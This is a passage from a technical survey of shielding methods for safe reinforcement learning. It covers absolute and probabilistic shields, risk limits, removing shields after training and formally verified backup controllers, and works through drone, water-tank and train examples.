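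Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to correct the estimate for the blocked action. One is to give the blocked action the same reward as the substitute. With a step size of 0.5, the estimate for opening the valve falls from 2 to 1.5 and eventually approaches 1. This is accurate as long as the shield is present, since trying to open the valve has the same effect as keeping it closed. The other is to penalize the blocked action. If the agent uses −1 as the result, the estimate falls to 0.5 after one update, and the agent prefers to keep the valve closed. Neither method guarantees that the final policy contains no unsafe actions, so the shield must stay in place after training.

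Krasowski and colleagues found that a penalty for each intervention improved training, but Alshiekh and colleagues found a case where it did not help. They tested a robot on a 15-by-9 grid, where it had to visit two coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or an opponent that circled the centre. Only the version that used rankings of three actions and no penalty found the best route. The versions that named a single action or used penalties settled on a worse route.

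The shield permitted the same moves in all these versions, so the best route was still open, but the agents failed to find it. Alshiekh and colleagues don't explain why, but penalties could mislead an agent if its table did not record where the opponent was. A move that is dangerous when the opponent is near can be the best one when the opponent is far away, and the agent would count the penalty against it in both situations. In Krasowski and colleagues' tasks, by contrast, interventions probably happened when the system was drifting away from where it should be, so the penalty and the reward encouraged the same behaviour.

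### What the shield guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties. The first is correctness, which means that the agent never breaks the rule and always has at least one permitted action. This holds because the agent starts in the winning region, where some action is always certain to keep it inside, and the shield permits only such actions. The agent therefore never leaves the region, which contains no breaches.

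The second property is minimal interference, which means that the shield blocks an action only if it has to. When the shield blocks an action, the abstraction allows a series of environment moves that would force a breach if the agent took that action. An environment that picks at random among all the moves the abstraction allows could have produced everything the agent has observed so far, and after the blocked action it would have some chance of making exactly those moves. A shield that permitted the action could therefore not guarantee the rule in that environment.

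Both properties depend on the abstraction. A vague abstraction makes the shield block more actions than necessary. If engineers measured the tank's inflow and found that it never exceeded 1.2 litres per second, the agent could safely open the valve at up to $99 - 3.6 = 95.4$ litres.

An abstraction that leaves out something possible is worse. If the inflow could reach 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could raise the level to 102. Also, once a reading contradicts the abstraction, the shield permits every action from then on. The shield only has to work in environments that match the abstraction, so the game counts as won for the agent when they don't match. A designer can at least use such a reading as an alarm, since it proves that the abstraction is wrong.

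A more detailed abstraction also produces a larger game. Könighofer and colleagues write that the time to solve a game is proportional to its size, and adding a variable with 100 possible values can make the game 100 times as large. This is consistent with the objection in *Safety Through Permissibility* (Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu, 2024) that the computation for shields of this kind grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. To limit that computation, the abstraction has to leave out as much as it safely can. The paper also objects that these shields take a lot of human work to model.

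### The best policy that the shield permits

A learning algorithm can still converge with a shield in place. Alshiekh and colleagues treat the environment and the shield together as a new Markov decision process. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes also converges on this one if two conditions hold.

First, the shield must not change during learning. If it picks substitute actions at random, the probabilities must stay the same. The argument therefore does not directly cover shields built from learned models, such as the one in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is updated every 1,000 episodes by default. Second, the agent must observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. In the tank, it needs to know how long the valve has been at its current setting. The agent does not need to observe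 the shield's state separately if the rule requires no memory and the current observation identifies the abstraction's state.

The optimum in this new process is the best policy the shield permits, which may not be the best overall. Suppose the heater is most efficient when the tank is nearly full. The best policy might be to open the valve whenever the level falls to 95 litres, which would rarely cause a breach. Under the shield, the agent has to wait until the level falls to 93. Training can take the agent to the best policy within this limit, but not beyond it.

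*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result for safety filters, which work like post-posed shields but apply directly to continuous states. A perfect filter overrides an action only when it could take the system out of the largest region in which the system can stay safe forever. If the agent trains with such a filter and keeps it afterwards, its policy can come as close as desired to the best policy that never fails.

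Oh and colleagues conclude that safety does not have to reduce performance. This is true if the agent is compared with the best policy that never fails, but that comparison leaves out any reward the agent could earn only by risking failure. Their theorem also requires a perfect filter. A filter that blocks some safe actions can rule out the best safe policy, and one that misses some unsafe actions can let the agent fail.

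An agent sometimes has to take a risk to collect more reward, as in Könighofer and colleagues' simulation of a delivery drone. In each cell, the wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course. A shield that allowed no risk made the drone fly around a building. Shields that allowed a small risk let it take a shorter route between the buildings, and it collected more reward.

### When a shield speeds up learning

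Convergence proofs say little about how long learning takes. A shield could slow it down by restricting what the agent can try, or speed it up by preventing wasted attempts. In most of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, it sped learning up:

| Task | Rules | Result with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| 9-by-9 grid | no crashes, no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | no breaches, faster learning |
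| 15-by-9 grid | no crashes into walls or the opponent | no breaches, best route found by only one version |
| Car driving around a block | no crashes into walls | no crashes, faster learning |
| *Seaquest*, a submarine video game | surface before oxygen runs out, but not too early without rescued divers | no breaches, no change in performance |
| Water tank | limits on water level and valve switching | same final policy, reached much sooner |

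The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the 9-by-9 grid, an unshielded agent trained with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the maximum reward.

These tests were favourable to shields because the abstractions of the two grids were exact, and the *Seaquest* shield read the depth, oxygen level and number of divers directly from the simulator, while the agent had to learn from images of the screen.

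*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) studies harder tasks, where the agent can't see its exact state and rarely receives a reward. The program tracks every state the agent could be in, given its past actions and observations, and the shield permits an action only if it is safe from all of them. The designer has to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. If the rule only forbids bad states, the designer's model may include transitions that never happen, as long as it includes every transition that can.

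Carr and colleagues' shields also keep the agent out of dead ends, where it can no longer reach its goal. Their example is an environment with three regions. The first is harmless but has no way to the goal, the second always leads to the goal, and the third carries a small risk of disaster. An agent that chooses at random enters the second region in only a third of its attempts. The shield blocks the other two regions, so the agent enters the second every time.

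The effect was large in a maze called Obstacle. The agent starts in an uncertain position, doesn't know exactly how far each move takes it, and observes only whether it has reached a trap or the exit. Without a shield, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, it could not crash and reached the exit after about 47 steps. The shielded agent therefore had examples of success before it had learned anything.

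A shield can also remove a reason to avoid the task. In another grid, Avoid, the agent has to reach a goal without being caught by patrolling robots. It receives 1,000 for reaching the goal, loses 1,000 if a robot catches it, and loses 1 for every step. The unshielded agent learned to stay in a corner. Its average return was −100, the same as hiding for a full episode of 100 steps, when the best possible was 991. A shield that prevents collisions removes the danger of leaving the corner.

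The benefit was much smaller in Evade, where the agent has to reach an exit while a faster robot pursues it. A random agent reached the exit about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one. The shield often blocked nothing, and the actions it did block had only a small chance of causing a collision. It also could not make the agent head for the exit. If the agent keeps trying every permitted action, it is guaranteed to get there eventually, but not within any set number of steps.

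Carr and colleagues also ran tests in which the agent could see the full state. In all six environments, it quickly learned the best policy even without a shield, so much of the shield's benefit in the original tasks came from making up for missing information. Giving the agent the list of possible states also helped, though less than the shield did.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, found that shielding helped greatly in a small grid with a patrolling adversary. The agent received 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for being caught and 0.01 for each step. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal without being caught. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary well, and its reward stayed low. The shield guarded against every possible move by the adversary, which in fact followed a fixed route, so the shield was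 stricter than necessary, but it still helped. A program generated the shield's model directly from the grid, so the test does not show how well the method works with a faulty model. The tool stores every state individually, which for now limits it to small environments.

In a second grid, the agent could slip into lava. The unshielded agent learned to collect a reasonable reward but slipped into the lava throughout training, so a good average return did not mean it was safe. The shields in this grid allowed a small risk, and the shielded agents had only a few accidents.

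Oh and colleagues' experiments suggest why the benefit varies so much. In one task, a simulated car earned more by driving fast around a circle close to a wall, so seeking reward also brought it closer to a crash. One of their filters checked each action by simulating whether the car could still stop safely. With this filter, the car had no accidents, learned much faster and reached a higher return than the unfiltered car. In the other task, the car had to drive to a goal, and the shortest path was often clear of obstacles. The same filter prevented all accidents but made less difference to the speed of learning.

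A shield helps most when an exploring agent would often run into danger, especially if an accident ends the episode before the agent can find a reward. It makes little difference when danger is rare or when the task is hard for other reasons.

### When pruning hides the reward

Könighofer and colleagues warn that a shield can also slow learning. It may prevent the agent from exploring thoroughly, and experience of unsafe states can help an agent generalise. For example, a drone that has hit a few walls in a simulator may learn to recognise walls elsewhere. A shielded drone lacks this experience, so in unfamiliar places it may keep choosing actions that the shield has to block.

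A shield is more likely to hide the reward from the agent if the designer blocks more actions than the safety rule requires. Politowicz and colleagues propose a shield that also blocks actions that can't be part of the best policy, even if they are harmless. Instead of a model, the designer gives the shield a list of forbidden actions for some states. Unsafe actions must end the episode with the lowest possible reward, so the agent can learn to avoid those missing from the list.

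This takes less work than solving a game, and the agent has fewer actions to explore. But the agent can still take an unsafe action if the list omits it, so Politowicz and colleagues' claim that their shields guarantee correctness is too strong. Their claim that the shields interfere as little as possible is also too strong, because the shields deliberately block harmless actions, which is more interference than Alshiekh and colleagues' definition allows.

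If the designer wrongly forbids an action that belongs to the best policy, the agent can't correct the mistake, just as it can't correct preconditions that are too strict. A game-based shield can also block such an action if its abstraction includes a danger that doesn't exist, but the designer can then look for the transition that caused the block.

### Taking the shield away

If an agent learns to avoid danger while a shield protects it, it might no longer need the shield after training. Carr and colleagues tested this with a policy gradient method. They trained agents for 5,000 episodes in each of their six environments and counted how often the agents broke the rule, which could happen at most once per episode. In two of the settings, they removed the shield after the first 1,000 episodes, either all at once or by applying it less and less often. The averages over the six environments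 were:

| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

After the shield was suddenly removed, the agents broke the rule in almost half of the remaining 4,000 episodes. They had learned how to reach the goal, but not what would happen if they took the actions the shield had blocked. An agent with a preemptive shield never tries those actions, so it has no reason to rate them as bad. A post-posed shield can make this worse if the agent gives blocked actions the same reward as their substitutes. The water-tank agent could learn that trying to open the valve at 95 litres is as good as keeping it closed, which is true only while the shield is in place.

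Gradual removal worked much better, and the agent's reward stayed close to that of an agent with a permanent shield. When the shield is inactive on only a few steps, the agent sometimes takes an unsafe action and receives a negative reward. It can then learn to avoid such actions while the shield still prevents most of the harm.

Carr and colleagues write in their abstract that agents remain safe after initial training with a shield. Their own figures don't fully support this, since the agents still broke the rule five times on average after the shield was gradually removed. The agents also learned to avoid unsafe actions partly by taking them, which is unacceptable if a single failure destroys the robot. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) points out that continued exploration after training adds to the danger. Random steps had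 the same effect in the cliff walk.

Carr and colleagues suggest removing a shield when it is too strict and a violation would be unfortunate but not dangerous. Removing it can also make the finished agent easier to verify, because a formal check then has to cover only the neural network.

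## What changes when a small risk of harm is allowed?

An absolute shield permits an action only if nothing bad can follow from it, so it permits nothing when every action carries some tiny risk. A designer can instead permit only the actions with the lowest achievable risk, but this leaves the agent little to explore. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, where one test used a five-by-three grid with slippery cells and a pit. An agent that cared only about reward had a 12.5% chance of falling into the pit. The strictest shield prevented every fall but allowed only 2% of the agent's choices. A designer willing to accept a 20% risk would not have needed a shield.

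### Comparing an action with the safest one

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a shield that judges each action by comparison. Let $v(s,a)$ be the lowest risk the agent can still achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$, assuming that it behaves as safely as possible from then on. A $\delta$-shield permits the action if

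$$\delta \cdot v(s,a) \;\le\; \min_{a'} v(s,a')$$

where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\delta = 1$ the shield permits only the safest actions, and at $\delta = 0$ it permits everything. At $\delta = 0.5$ an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one, so the ceiling is 4% where the safest action carries a 2% risk, and 40% where it carries 20%.

The limit on risk is relative because a fixed limit could block every action in a dangerous state. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a relative limit always permits at least one action. The same paper gives a reason to keep the shield after training. In a two-player version of the video game *Snake*, most policies learned behind such a shield behaved less safely than policies learned without one, even when training penalized the agent for the actions that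 the shield blocked.

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on *Pac-Man*, where the agent collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. The shield looked ten steps ahead. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the agent won 84% of its 300 training games with the shield and 4% without it. In the largest, with four ghosts, it won no games with or without the shield, because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the ghosts from surrounding it. However, the shield raised its average score there from −129 to 340. In a simulated warehouse, a forklift had to fetch packages without hitting other forklifts. It succeeded in 16% of training runs without a shield and in 71% when a shield covered the eight crossings nearest the exit.

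A strict shield can also stop the agent from making progress. Jansen and colleagues therefore lower $\delta$ when the agent gets stuck, which permits riskier actions, and restore it once progress resumes. The agent can then keep exploring, but the total risk depends partly on how often it gets stuck.

### Acceptable steps and an unacceptable total

Even with a fixed $\delta$, the shield does not limit the total risk. Heck and colleagues show this with an example, adapted here to the delivery drone. The drone passes two gaps between buildings and then lands. At each gap it can take a risk-free detour or a shortcut with a 10% chance of a crash. The landing always carries a 10% risk. The risk limit for the whole flight is 20%.

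| Route | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Two detours | 10% |
| One detour, one shortcut | $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$ |
| Two shortcuts | $1 - 0.9^3 = 27.1\%$ |

The drone may therefore take one shortcut, but not both. At the first gap, the risk is 10% with the detour and 19% with the shortcut, if the drone is careful afterwards. The figures are the same at the second gap, so a $\delta$-shield permits either both shortcuts or neither. It permits both if $\delta$ is at most $10/19$, or about 0.53, and the flight can then exceed the limit. Jansen and colleagues had acknowledged that a series of bad choices could make a breach likely.

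When some risk is allowed, a shield's designer must decide whether a risk still counts after the agent has survived it. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that takes four steps. At each step it can choose a harmless action or one with a 10% chance of disaster, and the limit over all four steps is 10%. Suppose it takes the risky action at the first step without harm. A shield could now permit the risky action again, because the agent can still keep the risk from this point on to 10%. But an agent that takes the risky action every time has a total risk of $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34%. A shield that counts the first risk would block a second one. A third design would never permit the risky action, but Könighofer and colleagues warn that such a rule often blocks everything.

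They prefer the first design because shields that track past risks tend to be conservative and hard to compute. They used it for the simulated drone that earned more reward when its shield allowed a small risk. With a threshold of 3% or 5% over the next 20 steps, that drone also learned faster than with a zero-risk shield or no shield. But the threshold applies again at every step, so it isn't the risk of a whole flight. To guarantee a limit for the whole flight, a designer needs a shield that tracks the risk already taken.

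### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Keeping count does not completely solve the problem. Ideally, a shield would bring every policy within the limit and never change a policy that is already within it. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield does both when safety must be absolute. But Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can do both.

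Suppose a gust carries the drone to the west or east side of a tower, with equal probability. Each side has a safe path and a path that always ends in a crash. The limit on the probability of a crash is 50%.

| Choice in the west | Choice in the east | Chance of a crash | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 0% | yes |
| fatal | safe | 50% | yes |
| safe | fatal | 50% | yes |
| fatal | fatal | 100% | no |

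Now suppose that some shield has both of the desired properties, and apply it to the policy in the last row. There are two cases:

1. *The shield changes the choice in the west.* When the drone is in the west, the shield knows only that the gust carried it there and that it is about to take the fatal path. It would know exactly the same about the policy in the second row, so it would change that policy as well. But that policy is within the limit, so the shield should have left it alone.
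2. *The shield does not change the choice in the west.* It must then change the choice in the east, because otherwise the drone is certain to crash. But in the east, the policy in the third row looks the same as the one in the last row. The shield would therefore change the third policy too, although it is also within the limit.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no such shield exists. Partial corrections, such as replacing the fatal choice with a coin toss, don't help, because the shield would still be changing a policy that was within the limit.

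Adding an earlier step extends the proof to other limits. For a limit of 10%, the drone in this step crashes with probability 5%, reaches the tower with probability 10%, and otherwise flies home safely. Its total risk is 5% plus a tenth of the risk at the tower, so it is within the limit exactly when the risk at the tower is at most 50%.

When the limit is zero, the shield can evaluate each branch separately, because one dangerous choice in either branch puts the whole policy over the limit. With any other limit below 1, the right decision in the west may depend on what the agent would have done in the east, which the shield can't observe on this flight.

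### Assuming the best or the worst

A shield can still make an assumption about the branches it doesn't see. Heck and colleagues' *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible there. Along the current run, it adds up how much riskier the agent's choices were than the safest ones:

$$\text{extra risk} = \sum_{k} \Pr(\text{the run reaches step } k)\,\big[v(s_k,a_k) - v(s_k)\big]$$

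Here $v(s_k)$ is the lowest achievable risk in state $s_k$. If the next choice would raise the sum above the limit minus $v(s_0)$, the shield allows only the safest actions.

On the flight with two gaps, the lowest achievable risk is 10%, so the drone has 10 percentage points to spare. The first shortcut uses 9 of them. The second would add 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, since the drone has only a 90% chance of getting that far. The total would exceed 10, so the shield blocks the second shortcut. But the optimistic shield fails at the tower. The drone has 50 points to spare there, and the fatal path in the west uses exactly 0.5 × 100 = 50. The fatal path in the east also fits, so the shield permits both and the drone always crashes.

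The *pessimistic* shield calculates risk as if the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible in the other branches. It permits a risky action only after the agent has avoided enough risk elsewhere on the same run. On the flight with two gaps, the most dangerous policy has a risk of 27.1%, which is 7.1 points above the limit. The shield blocks the first shortcut because taking it would not reduce this excess. The first detour lowers the worst possible risk by 8.1 points, so the drone may then take the second shortcut, for a total risk of 19%. At the tower, the pessimistic shield blocks both fatal paths, although the limit would allow one.

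Each shield therefore has one of the two ideal properties. The optimistic shield never changes a policy that is within the limit, and the pessimistic shield always enforces the limit. Both need memory because what they permit at the second gap depends on what the drone did at the first. Neither shield helped much in Heck and colleagues' experiments. The pessimistic shield behaved almost like the strictest one, and the optimistic shield was no better than a version of the $\delta$-shield.

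### Permitting as much as the limit allows

A better compromise is a *saturated* shield, which enforces the limit but would break it if it permitted any additional policy. At the tower, one saturated shield permits the fatal path only in the west and another only in the east. A third permits it on either side, but with a probability of at most 50%. None of them is the most permissive, because each permits something that the others forbid.

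Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but have no general algorithm for finding one. They approach it step by step:

1. They start with the strictest shield.
2. They take a recorded choice, together with everything that led up to it, and provisionally permit it.
3. They calculate the risk of the most dangerous policy that the shield would now permit. If this is within the limit, the permission stays. Otherwise, they withdraw it.
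4. They repeat this with the next recorded choice.

The order in which choices are recorded matters. If the first is the fatal path in the west, the shield can never permit the fatal path in the east, even if that path would have earned more reward.

The shield can also be expanded to permit more choices while the agent is acting. The first time the agent proposes a new choice, the shield blocks it, but may permit it from the next episode on. The change has to wait until then because a shield that changed during a flight could permit the fatal path on whichever side the gust had taken the drone, and every flight would end in a crash.

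Heck and colleagues compared the shields in four environments: the slippery grid, two drone delivery tasks, and the power management of a device with a battery. Each environment had three agents, which were greedy, timid or random, and three risk limits. Jansen and colleagues' original $\delta$-shield behaved like the strictest shield throughout. The agent could always avoid all risk, and no risky action is within a fixed multiple of zero. Heck and colleagues therefore also tested an additive version, which looks at the difference in risk instead of the ratio. The table gives the share of the agent's choices that each shield permitted in some of the tests:

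| Task, agent and limit | Strictest shield | Additive $\delta$-shield | Built from records, with memory | Built from records, without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery grid, greedy, 10% | 2% | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Small drone task, greedy, 20% | 21% | 100% (risk 24%) | 66% | 24% |
| Large drone task, greedy, 20% | 16% | 92% | 74% | 16% |
| Power management, greedy, 20% | 77% | 100% (risk 48%) | 91% | 92% |
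| Small drone task, random, 20% | 72% | 84% | 72% | 81% |

The additive $\delta$-shield often permitted almost all actions or almost none beyond the safest ones, and it exceeded the limit in a third of the 36 combinations. The shields built from records always stayed within the limit, and they usually permitted more than any other shield that did so. With a 20% limit, they were usually close to their final permissiveness after 40,000 construction steps. They were slower than the strictest shield but processed at least 700 queries per second.

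The last row is discouraging for exploration. An agent that acts at random resembles a learner at the start of training, yet the shield with memory permitted it no more than the strictest shield did. This is probably because each permission applies only to one exact history, and a random agent rarely repeats a history. The version without memory attaches permissions to states, so it can reuse them. All the agents tested had fixed policies, so the results show how much of an agent's behaviour each shield leaves intact but provide no direct evidence about learning.

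### Making the allowance part of the state

The shield at the tower has to guess what the agent would do on the other side. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the guess by making the agent divide up the risk in advance. They add a number $q$ to each state, the highest probability of a breach that the agent may still run from there. The drone starts with $q$ equal to the limit for the flight. Whenever it acts, it also assigns an allowance $q(s')$ to every state $s'$ where it might end up. The shield enforces two conditions:

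$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q(s') \le q \qquad\text{and}\qquad q(s') \ge v(s') \text{ for every } s'$$

The first condition keeps the average risk allowance the agent assigns from exceeding the allowance it has. The second keeps it from assigning a state an allowance lower than the unavoidable risk there. An unsafe state needs an allowance of 1 because the safety breach has already happened.

Suppose the drone has an allowance of 10%. Its next move leads to a calm cell with probability 0.8 and to a gusty one, where the risk is at least 20%, with probability 0.2. The gusty cell therefore uses at least 0.2 × 20 = 4 percentage points of the allowance. This leaves at most 6 points for the calm cell, so its own allowance can be at most 6 / 0.8 = 7.5%.

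The proof of the guarantee works backwards from the end of a run. If the risk from each possible next state is no higher than its allowance, the risk from the current state is at most the average of those allowances, which the first condition keeps at or below $q$. Repeating this argument back to the start shows that the total risk is no higher than the original limit. If an action is too risky for the current allowance, the agent can still choose randomly between it and a safer one, with suitable probabilities.

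At the tower, the allowances for west and east can total at most 100%. The drone can assign all of it to one side, or assign 50% to each and take the fatal path half the time. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which covers shields that use only what the agent has done so far. Here, the shield also uses the amount of risk the agent has reserved for the branch it didn't enter.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the best policy in this larger MDP is as good as the best policy within the risk limit in the original MDP, even if that policy uses memory. This result requires exact values of $v$. Their program instead computes upper bounds on $v$, which keep the agent safe but make the shield slightly too strict. The resulting loss of reward shrinks to zero as the bounds tighten, if some policy has a risk strictly below the limit.

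The method also requires a finite number of states and known transition probabilities for everything that affects safety. In *Pac-Man*, the model must include the ghost but can leave out the coins, and it still has more than 100,000 states. When an agent has to estimate these risks from experience, as in the later method ProSh, the guarantee depends on how good the estimates are.

### Results in Bridge Crossing and other tasks

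Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combined their shield with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. They compared it with PPO alone, with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), and with PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty on the cost as the primal-dual methods do. The tasks included *Pac-Man*, managing a data buffer, and several grids in which the agent sometimes slipped in the wrong direction. The limits ranged from 0.1% to 5%.

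The shielded agent stayed within the limit in every task, both during and after training. It reached or nearly reached the maximum reward in all the grids. In most tasks it learned only slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian seemed to learn the constraint, but neither earned a good reward in every task.

The exception on speed was Bridge Crossing, a 20-by-20 grid with lava between the start and the goal. The agent slipped on 4% of its moves, and its risk of falling into the lava had to stay below 1%. Unshielded PPO learned the task almost immediately, while the shielded agent took far longer. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues explain that the shortest route, straight up, is too dangerous, so the shielded agent had to learn to cross a bridge in one version of the map and go around the lava in the other. It also had to learn how to assign its allowed risk, and they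 acknowledge that the larger set of states and actions can slow learning. Even so, no task took more than 100,000 steps.

The low limits may have put CPO and PPO-Lagrangian at a disadvantage, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues repeated some tests with a limit of 50%. In the smallest coloured grid and the buffer task, CPO now found the best policy, but much more slowly than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian did not find it in either test. Neither method converged within a million steps in either version of Bridge Crossing. The shielded agent did better partly because the shield's designer supplied the probabilities that affect safety, while the other two methods had to learn about danger from accidents.

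### Spending risk on exploration

When the model already gives the risks, the agent explores only to find reward. But some of that exploration uses up part of its risk allowance, leaving less for elsewhere. On the flight with two gaps, if the drone tries the first shortcut and survives, its allowance falls from 20% to (20 − 10) / 0.9, or 11.1%. Landing alone carries a 10% risk, so the drone can take the second shortcut on only about 12% of such flights. If it had taken the first detour, it could have taken the second shortcut every time.

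The drone can also lose some of its risk allowance without using it. If, at the tower, it assigns the whole allowance to the west side and the gust carries it east, it has to take the safe path there. To learn about both sides, it has to change the assignment from one flight to the next.

Random exploration uses up the agent's risk allowance, so a drone that takes random risks near its base may have only the safest actions left by the time it reaches an unfamiliar part of the city. An agent that sets itself a distant goal, as GLIB does, could save its allowance for the place it is going to investigate, although none of these experiments combined such goals with a risk allowance.

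The allowance also renews with each episode. In Bridge Crossing, 200,000 training steps at no more than 600 steps per episode make at least 333 episodes. An agent that took the full 1% risk in each one would fall into the lava at least three times on average while staying within the limit. These falls are harmless in a simulator, but if a real drone can't be replaced, the limit has to apply to the whole of training. If a manoeuvre has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the drone, a 1% limit then allows only ten attempts.

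A designer could instead divide a total risk of 1% equally among 1,000 training flights, leaving 0.001% for each. A limit that strict may bring back the original problem. Even a limit of 1% per flight raised the share of permitted choices for the greedy agent only from 21% to 22% in Heck and colleagues' small drone task, and it made no difference in the large one.

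## Can a controller for continuous motion be proved safe while it learns?

Most of the shields described so far work from a finite list of states and the actions permitted in each. A real drone's position, speed and thrust can take any value within a range, so no such list can be complete.

A designer can divide each variable's range into small intervals and treat every combination of intervals as one state. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) does this for a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. The shield treats everything beyond the robot's sensors as unsafe, so the robot enters a place only after it has seen that it is clear. Updating the shield takes up to a few seconds per step. But at 50 intervals per variable, a robot with two coordinates and a heading has 125,000 states. A drone needs about twelve variables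 for its position, velocity, orientation and rotation, which makes more than $10^{20}$ states.

### A formula instead of a list

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, illustrate the alternative with a train that must stop before a point $e$ on the track. If the train is at position $x$ with speed $v$ and can brake at rate $B$, it needs a distance of $v^2/2B$ to stop. It can therefore still stop in time whenever

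$$x + \frac{v^2}{2B} \le e$$

The states that satisfy this inequality form an invariant, a set of states that some controller can keep the system in forever. Here that controller only has to brake as hard as possible. While the train brakes, $x$ grows at rate $v$ and the braking distance shrinks at the same rate, so the left side of the inequality stays constant. A controller known to keep the system in the invariant can serve as a backup policy, which takes over when the learner proposes an unsafe action.

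The learner may do anything that leaves the train inside the invariant at the next decision. Suppose it decides every $T$ seconds whether to brake or to accelerate at rate $A$. It may accelerate if

$$x + vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \le e$$

The first three terms give the train's position after $T$ seconds of acceleration, and the last is the braking distance from its new speed. With $v = 20$ m/s, $A = 0.5$ m/s², $B = 1$ m/s² and $T = 1$ second, the train needs 200 metres to stop but may accelerate only if at least 230.4 metres remain. If it accelerated with 220 metres left, it would overshoot by about 10 metres.

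To prove such a controller safe, the designer must show that the system starts in the invariant, that the invariant contains no unsafe state, and that no permitted action leads out of it. Feng and colleagues write these proofs in differential dynamic logic, a language for systems that combine a program's decisions with continuous motion, and check them with the proof assistant KeYmaera X. Because the proof keeps $A$, $B$, $T$ and $e$ as symbols, it covers every speed and position, even between decisions. While the train runs, the shield only has to evaluate the inequality.

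### When reality departs from the model

Nathan Fulton and André Platzer brought such proofs into reinforcement learning in 2018 with a method called justified speculative control. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) summarises how the method derives two checks from a proof. The *controller monitor* checks whether the proved controller could have taken the proposed action. The *model monitor* checks whether the model allows the change that followed the last action.

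As long as both checks succeed, the proof applies and the agent stays safe. If the model monitor detects a mismatch, the agent may experiment with actions outside the proved set and try to return to conditions that the model describes. The proof assumes that the model is right, so during these experiments it doesn't guarantee that any action is safe, including those of the backup policy.

The monitor may also detect the mismatch too late. Suppose wet leaves reduce the train's braking rate from 1 to 0.7 m/s². At 20 m/s, it then needs 286 metres to stop. If it starts to brake with 210 metres left, which the old invariant allowed, the model monitor will soon detect that the train is slowing down too little, but no action can prevent the overshoot. Full braking would still be the best choice, so experimenting would only make the overshoot worse. Speculation makes more sense when the mismatch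 is harmless in itself, such as a car ahead moving in a way the model didn't anticipate, and the agent has room to try several responses.

### Reading positions from images

The monitors need the positions of objects. Earlier work usually took these straight from the simulator, but a real robot has to extract them from a camera image. Before reinforcement learning begins, Hunt and colleagues train an object detector on images made by pasting one picture of each dangerous object onto a background in many positions and rotations. The monitor allows for the detector's largest possible error when it calculates distances. If it rejects an action, the system picks a safe action at random.

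The detector only has to find objects that matter for safety, so the designer needs no symbols for whatever earns reward. In one game, the agent collects X's and must avoid O's. The monitor receives the positions of the agent and the O's, while the policy network learns about the X's from the raw image.

Hunt and colleagues tested the method on four simple two-dimensional tasks. Without a monitor, PPO took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions during training, depending on the task, compared with none with the monitor. The rewards were similar in three tasks. In the fourth, where a car had to follow another at a set distance, the monitored agent earned 967 and the unmonitored one 529. One task rewarded the agent for cleaning up messes, and each obstacle it hit turned into new messes, so it could earn more reward by hitting obstacles. A monitor that ignores reward prevents the agent from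 doing this.

The guarantee assumes that the detector never misplaces an object by more than the stated margin. That is plausible when the objects are a few fixed drawings, but nobody has proved it even then, and locating objects on a real street is much harder.

### Updating the backup policy during learning

In all these methods, the designer fixes the backup policy and its invariant before learning starts. If the backup policy brakes very early, its invariant may exclude many states that a better controller could handle safely, and the learner never visits them. Replacing the backup policy with the learner's own neural network would remove this problem, but would require verifying the network again after every update. In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020), Anderson, Verma and colleagues report that the best available tools could not verify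 a single network from their tasks within half an hour.

Their system, REVEL, avoids this by combining a neural policy $f$ with a symbolic policy $g$ that is simple enough to verify. The symbolic policy divides the states into regions and uses a linear formula in each. Let $\phi$ be an invariant for $g$, and let $P^\#(s,a)$ be the set of all states that could follow action $a$ in the worst case. The combined policy is

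$$h(s) = \begin{cases} f(s) & \text{if } P^\#(s, f(s)) \subseteq \phi \\ g(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

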